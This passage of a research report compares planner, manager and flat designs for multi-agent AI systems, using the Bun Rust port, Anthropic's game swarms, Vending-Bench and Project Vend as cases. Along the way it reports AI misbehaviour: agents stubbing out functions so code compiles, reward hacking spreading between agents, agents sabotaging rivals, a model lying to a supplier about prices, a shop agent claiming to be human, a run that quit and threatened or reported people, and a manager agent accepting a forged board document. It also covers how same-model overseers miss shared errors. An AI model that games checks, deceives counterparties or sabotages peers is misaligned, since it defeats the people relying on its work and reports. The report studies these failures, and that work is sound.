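
The agents could have used SQLite to get the right answer to any of those queries, but they had to think of running them. In the compiler project, the failing tests also served as a list of what was left to do. The database project's budget was small too, and its agents often sat idle after reaching their usage limits, so they might have added the missing features with more time.

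Of the project's 154 commits, 84 (55%) did nothing but claim, release or tidy up locks. This is less wasteful than it sounds, because a lock is a tiny text file, and if every task takes one commit to claim and one to complete, half of all commits will be claims. The developer considered duplicated code a bigger problem, but an agent for removing it ran only once, at the end, and stopped partway through.

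### Bun: a person in the planner's place

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used 64 Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. The port covered 535,496 lines in 1,448 files and took 11 days. Sumner writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the port would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5.

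Sumner divided the work into phases and the agents into four groups of sixteen. Within each phase, a program written by Claude handed out the pieces:

1. Agents translated the files one by one, following a guide that came out of three hours of discussion between Sumner and Claude.
2. The Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, and the program shared them out among the agents.
3. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

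For each piece, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. The hierarchy had a person at the top and an ordinary program below, which assigned tasks already separated by a file list, a compiler or a test suite. Most of the design came from the old code.

The port came closest to planning by agents in the one part that needed a new division of the code. Sumner wanted to split Bun into about 100 packages, but many pieces of the old code had circular dependencies. Some agents worked out and wrote down where each piece should go, and then others moved the code.

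Sumner supervised throughout, reading the agents' output for most of the 11 days and having Claude change the programs when something went wrong. Within two minutes of the first full translation run, agents sharing a folder were undoing one another's work with git commands, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile did so by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of justification. The agents didn't need constant attention, though. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, notes that they worked through the compiler errors from midnight until late morning, while the team slept. Gergely thinks a similar port would need an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite.

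Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the port only when it passed the suite on all six platforms. The port still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. One occurred because Bun needed a step that was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the feature that worked during development failed for users.

### What a test oracle can replace

A strong test oracle can do much of a planner's routine work. The failed tests serve as a list of tasks, and the results show whether a worker's report is true. The oracle can also recover information lost in a handoff. In the museum example, a test that checked a few old objects against their known sizes in centimetres would expose the mistake with inches, no matter which agent had forgotten the unit.

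The initial division of a project into parts is much harder to replace with an oracle. Lattner found that the C compiler's first major commit set out its basic architecture, which closely followed the textbook design of existing compilers. Bun's agents copied the structure of the Zig version, and the six database agents started from one session's outline. In all three projects, most of the structure was in place before the parallel work began. Lin's SQLite planners had to devise the structure themselves, and their swarms succeeded without seeing any of SQLite's tests. Planners can evidently make up for a missing test suite, at least when they have a precise manual.

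Regehr knows of no good automatic test for architecture, and thinks duplication, ease of maintenance and security are also hard to test. In one example, an agent used a large existing test suite to build a program that reads web pages, but the design was hard to extend. The program's human author had to guide the agent through a reorganisation.

An oracle doesn't always make parallel work worthwhile, either. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, also at Anthropic, had Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The program's calculations form a chain, so a small error early on can shift everything after it. Mishra-Sharma (2026) argues in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* that such a task may suit a single agent that works in sequence and starts subagents when it needs them. Claude used an established program as its oracle, and over a few days its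 own program came within 1% of the established one across its outputs, though not in every regime. For a while Claude tested only one set of physical assumptions, which hid many bugs.

A precise oracle can also support very long runs. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models must rebuild existing programs and match their output exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. On one of the largest tasks, a single run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, about an eighth as much as the C compiler.

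## Agents building a game together, with and without a chief executive

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes experiments in which swarms of agents had 12 hours to build an open-world fantasy game, played as text in a web browser. A test suite can check a compiler or a database, but it can't show whether a game is worth playing. Anthropic wanted to see how well agents coordinate when they depend on one another's work. In one version, it put a single agent in charge.

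### Three prompts and no good games

The swarms ranged from 10 to 80 agents. Every agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the agents in a swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Mythos Preview) with three prompts:

- Plain: the agents should form teams and work together.
- Prescribed roles: the agents should form particular kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing.
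- "CEO hierarchy": one agent is the chief executive, and the others take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and all three produced bad games. The games ran at speeds that didn't suit people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games and thinks the models still need a lot of human direction.

The games were all so poor that the experiment could hardly have shown that a chief executive improves the product. Cursor's SQLite experiment had the opposite problem, because every graded run of the new swarm reached 100%. Anthropic also doesn't report a single-agent attempt, so we don't know whether any swarm got further than one agent would have in 12 hours.

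### Merged changes and shared files

The models did differ in how they worked together, which Anthropic measured in two ways. The first was the share of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end of the run. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that doesn't affect the main version of the program until someone merges it.

The other measure, code sharing, measures how much an agent works on files that other agents also write. For each of the agent's files, Anthropic calculates the proportion written by other agents. It then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote a larger share. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of the combat file and 10% of the map file. Other agents wrote the remaining 10% and 90%, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. A simple average would be 50%, which would make an agent that mostly works alone look like a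 close collaborator. Anthropic reports the median score in each swarm.

Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but left most of their changes unmerged. Their pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. In swarms of 80, the Sonnet agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus agents opened 980, or about one per agent per hour, and both closed few of them. The share they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80.

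Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because their agents hardly shared any files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, merged a large share of its changes while its agents also worked on shared files. Its agents shared more code than the other models' agents did, but the amount was still not high.

Anthropic treats the low sharing as a failure to work together, but it could also be a sign of good planning. Cursor deliberately reduced the number of agents editing the same file, and its new swarm did much better than the old one. Separate files become a problem when the pieces have to fit together and no agent has made sure they do. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would need to measure how well the parts of each game worked together. A swarm can merge every change and still build a bad game, as Sonnet 5's swarms did.

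An earlier benchmark, *CooperBench* (Khatua and Zhu, 2026), does include a single agent for comparison. Pairs of coding agents had to add two features to the same program. The features could be written separately but might conflict. On average, the pairs had a 30% lower success rate than one agent that did both jobs. That was in January 2026, and newer models were better at merging in Anthropic's experiment, which suggests that the gap may have narrowed.

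### A job title is a weak form of hierarchy

A good objection to treating the game experiment as evidence against hierarchy is that Anthropic created the hierarchy only by changing the prompt. Anthropic describes nothing that made the other agents wait for assignments or stopped the chief executive from writing code itself. It also does not report how many assignments the chief executive gave or how often the others followed them. In Cursor's engineered hierarchy, by contrast, planners did no coding and could pass whole branches of the work to subplanners.

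In the largest swarms, one chief executive could also become a bottleneck, as Cursor's integrator did. If each of 79 subordinates finished one change an hour, one of them would need a new task every 46 seconds on average.

Geng tested a manager with much more support from software. The manager first works out which parts of the job depend on others, and a worker can start a part only after everything that part depends on has been merged. Each worker has its own copy of the code, tests its changes before submitting them, and must resolve any conflicts it causes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the average score from 57.2% to 63.3% on reproducing research papers in code, and from 53.1% to 59.1% on writing Python libraries. The cost about doubled on the papers and more than quadrupled on the libraries. Doubling a single agent's step limit brought little improvement and sometimes lowered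 its score, so the team's gain probably did not come from extra steps alone. Several separate attempts by a single agent would have been a harder baseline to beat.

Geng's design combines a manager with tests, separate workspaces and a fixed order of work, so the manager may account for only part of the gain. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), a study from Leiden University, isolates the effect of the manager's authority. For each of 43 laptops, a hierarchical team and a flat team, each with five agents, wrote a business report. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice in the hierarchical teams but could only comment in the flat ones.

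The flat teams' reports scored slightly higher for usefulness and clarity, and the hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens. The difference seems to come from the revisions, because the hierarchical teams' first drafts were about the same as the flat teams' reports. When told to revise, the writer kept most of its draft and added hedging words such as "may" and "could". The flat teams' advantage is uncertain because language models gave the quality scores, and two human raters disagreed about which reports were better. The increase in hedging is more reliable because a program counted the words.

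Agachan and colleagues conclude that giving a manager authority is worthwhile when it can verify the work but harmful when it can only offer an opinion. That would help explain why managers seem more useful in Geng's coding tasks, which mostly have tests, than in game design.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) found that how agents coordinate can matter a great deal when software enforces it. In one arrangement, a coordinator assigned roles to the other agents, which then worked in parallel. In another, agents worked in a fixed order, read the finished work of those before them, and chose their own roles. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 14% higher than the coordinator. In a pilot with a weaker model, however, the coordinator scored 27% higher than agents that chose their roles simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices. The tasks were things like planning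 a security migration rather than building a working program, and a language model judged the answers.

Dochkina's software controlled what each agent could see before it acted, while Anthropic gave one agent a title in the prompt and left the rest of the scaffold unchanged. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that a title has little effect, but we can infer little from it about a hierarchy like Cursor's.

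### Searching for flaws together

Swarms did better in Anthropic's experiment on finding security flaws, where the agents did not need each other's results. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them all to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. For comparison, independent agents searched parts of the code that Anthropic had assigned to them in advance.

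With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the independent agents used about 310,000. But about half of the swarm's findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search. Counting only flaws in those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per finding.

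Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to look where flaws were easiest to find. A fairer test would give the independent agents the same freedom and 27 million tokens. The swarm's agents did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such coordination to eventually beat independent searching. For now the methods seem to complement each other, since the swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws the independent agents found.

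This is mainly evidence that a swarm can do more work in parallel. An agent that misses a flaw does not affect another agent's search, but a mistake in a game's combat system can break everything built on it.

### Facts spread over four agents

Planners usually have to rely on reports from agents that each saw part of the evidence. Losing information between agents is an old problem. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of early multi-agent systems into 14 kinds, including withholding information. Problems with the system's design and instructions made up 42% of failures, poor coordination between agents 37%, and weak checking of the results 21%. The paper's final version covered more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

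Those systems used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, whose agents have fixed roles in software development. Clearer role descriptions improved its success by 9.4%, and an extra checking step by 15.6%. The researchers suspected that better models alone would not solve such problems. The game experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since newer models merged their changes much more successfully.

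But most models in another of Anthropic's tests still failed to pool what they knew. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or properties. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but the facts that each agent alone knew would together reveal the right one.

Suppose the museum is choosing between two databases, A and B. All four agents know the same three advantages of A, and each also knows one advantage of B that the others don't. If every advantage counts equally, B is better, with four advantages to A's three. But each agent knows only one of B's advantages, so if each just reports which database looks better, the group will choose A unanimously.

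In Anthropic's test, the agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had trouble sharing and weighing the facts rather than understanding them.

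Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found a similar gap on 65 tasks with 15 older models. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Discussion helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven.

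Li and colleagues also tested remedies. On three of the tasks, instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy from 23% to 47%. On a set of 18 tasks, attaching all of each agent's facts to its first message raised accuracy from 4% to 93%. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion raised it only to 24%, since a summary can't include facts that nobody has mentioned.

A simple procedure also raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same 18 tasks to 80%. Over two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and voted.

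### Plans made from partial reports

These groups had no planner, but the results suggest that one could help if it received all the important facts, because it would then be in the same position as the single agent that was nearly always right. But if the workers send only their conclusions, the planner may receive four reports in favour of database A and reasonably take their agreement as strong evidence.

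Such a report can be accurate and still useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. A planner learns nothing from these two estimates, but it could work out whether the delivery was correct if each agent named the connector it knew about.

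A planner therefore needs to ask for the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for all of it without losing the benefit of a short record. Chu and Shen's experiments suggest that it helps to tell the worker what the planner needs to know. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries and another needed one of them, with messages limited to 64 tokens. The second agent got the right answer in all 100 cases when it could ask for the entry, but in 74 when the first agent had to send what it could without knowing which entry mattered.

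Workers that know nothing about the wider project can't tell which facts others will need, as with the inches in the museum's catalogue. On long projects, planners often don't know what to ask either, because the need for a fact may not become clear until days later. Shared files can help by keeping the evidence available, but an agent still has to look for it.

Agents may fail even when they have all the information they need. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports cases where agents gathered nearly all of it and still gave the wrong answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when told who the expert was, because they compromised between the expert's view and the others'. A planner that averages its workers' opinions could make the same mistake.

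Mythos 5's result shows that a stronger model can do much better on such tasks. But 85% may still be too low for a long plan, since ten independent decisions at that rate would all be right only 20% of the time. Real decisions should usually be easier, because Anthropic chose shared facts that pointed to the wrong answer. Agents on real projects can also discover mistakes by running the program.

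### Copies that make the same choices

Agents running on the same model may also produce similar ideas. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another swarm's agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

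Identical choices can also overwhelm a shared resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity, and many wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to be wrong on the same questions. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. Errors were less correlated among agents running on different models, but ten such agents would still be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters. Such shared errors weaken both voting and reviews by other copies.

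Here a planner has a clear advantage over a swarm of agents with identical instructions, because it can give each agent a different part of the game to build or a different cause of a bug to investigate. A person or a simple program can also divide the work, as random file selection did for the C compiler. But if the planner runs on the same model as its workers, the workers may not notice a bad plan, because they might have made the same one.

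Shared records can also spread bad behaviour that is rare in agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 agents never copied a cheat. Contradictory assignments can be even worse. When Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program into three different languages, agents using every model it tested began sabotaging their rivals, though 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

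## Running a shop for months, with and without a manager

Running a shop has no set endpoint, unlike writing a compiler, which can end when the last test passes. The agent has to keep ordering stock, setting prices and paying bills, and each decision affects the cash and goods available later. Most of these decisions are easy, so an agent that fails has probably lost track of the business rather than faced a problem too hard for it. Anthropic has run a real shop, first with a single agent and later with another agent as chief executive, supervising the shopkeeper.

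### One agent and a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench*. The agent looked for suppliers with a search engine, ordered by email, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. A subagent did the physical jobs, such as stocking the machine and collecting cash. The main agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its record, but it could save and look up notes.

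A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours and used about 25 million tokens.

One person also tried the task, without preparation, and covered 67 simulated days in five hours. At that pace, a simulated year would take about 27 hours, so by METR's measure a year of vending is a task of a few working days. Much of the work is repetitive, and it mainly tests whether an agent can keep doing simple things correctly.

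The models of early 2025 often could not run a shop successfully for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, averaged $2,218 in cash and stock at the end, compared with $844 for a person. But only three of its five runs ended with more than the $500 it started with.

### A delivery that had not arrived

Every model had runs that collapsed, usually after the agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its subagent to stock the machine. The goods were not due until later in the day, so the subagent reported an error. The agent only had to wait, but it typically looked for someone to fix the problem or gave up.

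In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee was still being charged, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, and it began selling again.

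Backlund and Petersson tested whether the collapses came from a full memory. For nine models, they compared the average day the record reached the 30,000-token limit with the average day sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory filled. They concluded that a growing record could not be the only cause.

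The low correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro and rises to 0.81 without it. Even the higher correlation would not show that a full memory causes collapse, because a model that writes more each day fills its memory sooner and also gets through fewer days in 2,000 messages. A comparison of GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of its record visible is more informative. The model did worse when it could see more.

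The collapses look more like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a model makes more mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in its context. An agent that has written twenty messages about a missing delivery reads all twenty before writing the next. A context reset would remove those messages, but the false belief would remain if the agent had copied it into its notes. A manager could also help by checking what was in the storeroom instead of relying on the agent's account.

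### A simulated year without a collapse

The best models can now run a shop alone for a full year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also provides better tools for notes and reminders. The top models use their tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average final balance, at $15,515. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 at about an eighth of the cost.

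A hierarchy is evidently not necessary for this kind of long run. Better models, perhaps helped by the better notes, were enough.

The balance has also become a worse measure of coherence, since much of it now depends on bargaining. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and some of its bargaining was dishonest. In one run, it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices about 21% lower than it had actually paid. A manager that looked only at profit would have had no reason to object.

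Newer benchmarks vary the type and size of the business. *MerchantBench* (2026) simulates a year of running an online shop, and *AutoVend* (2026) examines how performance changes with the size of a vending operation.

### A chief executive for the office shop

In mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a collaboration with Andon Labs, named the agent Claudius and had it choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

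In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) and had much better tools. A customer database tracked orders and suppliers, and the inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could check suppliers' prices in a web browser, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods.

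Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a chief executive called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back through a Slack channel. In one message, Cash demanded approval of all financial decisions and banned margins below 50%.

The number of discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which meant losing all the revenue from a sale. It refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many.

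Anthropic does not report what these concessions cost, so Cash may not have saved any money. Suppose discounts used to cost $1,000 a month, refunds $300 and store credits $200. If the average size of each stayed the same, they would now cost $200, $900 and $400, and the total would still be $1,500.

The shop did improve. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive.

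Cash and Claudius were also bad at ending conversations. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE", and Claudius replied that this was the pinnacle of achievement. Cash was supposed to keep Claudius on course, but in these conversations it drifted off course too. Anthropic eventually stopped them with firmer instructions.

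Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claudius follow procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time instead of guessing. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic also considers Clothius a success, partly because it had a clearly separate job and let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

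This was not a controlled experiment, because over the same months Anthropic changed Claudius's models, tools and instructions and the agents it worked with, and employees were getting tired of pressing it for deals. The verdict on Cash is the opinion of people who watched it work, though the refunds and approvals are good evidence for it.

### Why a copy makes a weak manager

Cash often failed to catch Claudius's mistakes because it made them too. When an engineer proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, Claudius saw no problem and Cash called the idea brilliant. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Later, Wall Street Journal reporters testing the shop produced a fake board document suspending Cash's powers. Cash talked it over with Claudius and accepted it, and everything in the shop became free.

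Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to act like a friend rather than a business. Cash had the same training, so an appeal that worked on Claudius was likely to work on Cash.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

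p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a shopkeeper and its manager would each accept 30% of bad deals.

| Manager | Correlation | Bad deals that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 30%, errors independent | 0 | 9% |
| Accepts 30%, same family of models | 0.36 | 17% |
| Accepts 30%, different family | 0.26 | 14% |
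| Accepts 10%, same family | 0.36 | 8% |

The error rates are invented, but the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one method on 15 open models. In this example, a more accurate manager helps much more than one from another family. This is consistent with their measurements, in which pairing models from different families lowered shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one method and raised them slightly with another.

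Two copies of one model probably make more correlated errors than two different but related models, especially if the manager learns about each deal from the worker. Better models may not remove the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

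The shop's records and procedures did not depend on a second opinion from the same model. The inventory system shows the cost of a tungsten cube however persuasive the customer is, and a payment link can let Claudius collect money before spending any. These tools serve some of the same purposes as a test oracle in programming, and a single agent can use them. Software could also have enforced Cash's 50% margin. Instead, Cash had to apply its own rules, and it approved about eight out of nine requests for leniency. Rules also have gaps, and none of the shop's procedures caught the onion contract.

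### Managers in controlled tests

A study of software repair gives a cleaner comparison of managed and unmanaged agents than the shop experiments do. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a cheap model, try to fix 50 bugs in real software. Working alone, it fixed 22. Under a manager that also ran on GPT-5-mini, it fixed 21 and used about five times as many tokens. Under a manager running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, it fixed 32.

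The difference of one bug is too small to be meaningful, but the extra tokens produced no visible improvement. The managers could not see the code, so they relied on the worker's reports. The weaker manager wrote plausible plans that were based on misreadings of those reports or referred to files that did not exist, and the worker carried them out.

On a larger set of 200 bugs, the Sonnet manager raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 51% to 62%. Sonnet working alone reached 60%, about the same as the team. When Sonnet only reviewed finished work, the team reached 53%. Most of the benefit came from telling the worker what to investigate and how to fix the bug. Cash mainly set targets and ruled on requests, which is closer to reviewing.

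A manager built on the same model seems to do much better in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026). Five agents repeatedly decided how much money to put into a shared fund. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each agent earns more by holding back. Agents running on Grok 3 contributed something 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with a manager that could fine them.

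However, the managed agents could also talk to one another, while the unmanaged ones could not. In a separate test without a manager, letting agents talk raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%. The manager may therefore explain only a small part of the increase.

A fairer comparison used groups of different models that could talk to each other with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, the least cooperative model. These managers saw exactly what each agent had contributed, and the fines they set took effect automatically. This fits Agachan and colleagues' conclusion that authority helps when a manager can verify the work. But the agents were not good at judging managers. In 27 elections, groups running on a single model never replaced their manager.

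### Real businesses in 2026

Andon Labs has kept the chief executive in its later businesses but given it more specialised subordinates. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with subagents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. However, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate report that one Andon Labs shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

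In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, run at the end of November 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses. Each business received $1,000, and its agent could start subagents. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little, though it made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 on advertising and other costs. Three days is very little time for a new business to find customers, and the benchmark compared models rather than agents with and without subagents.
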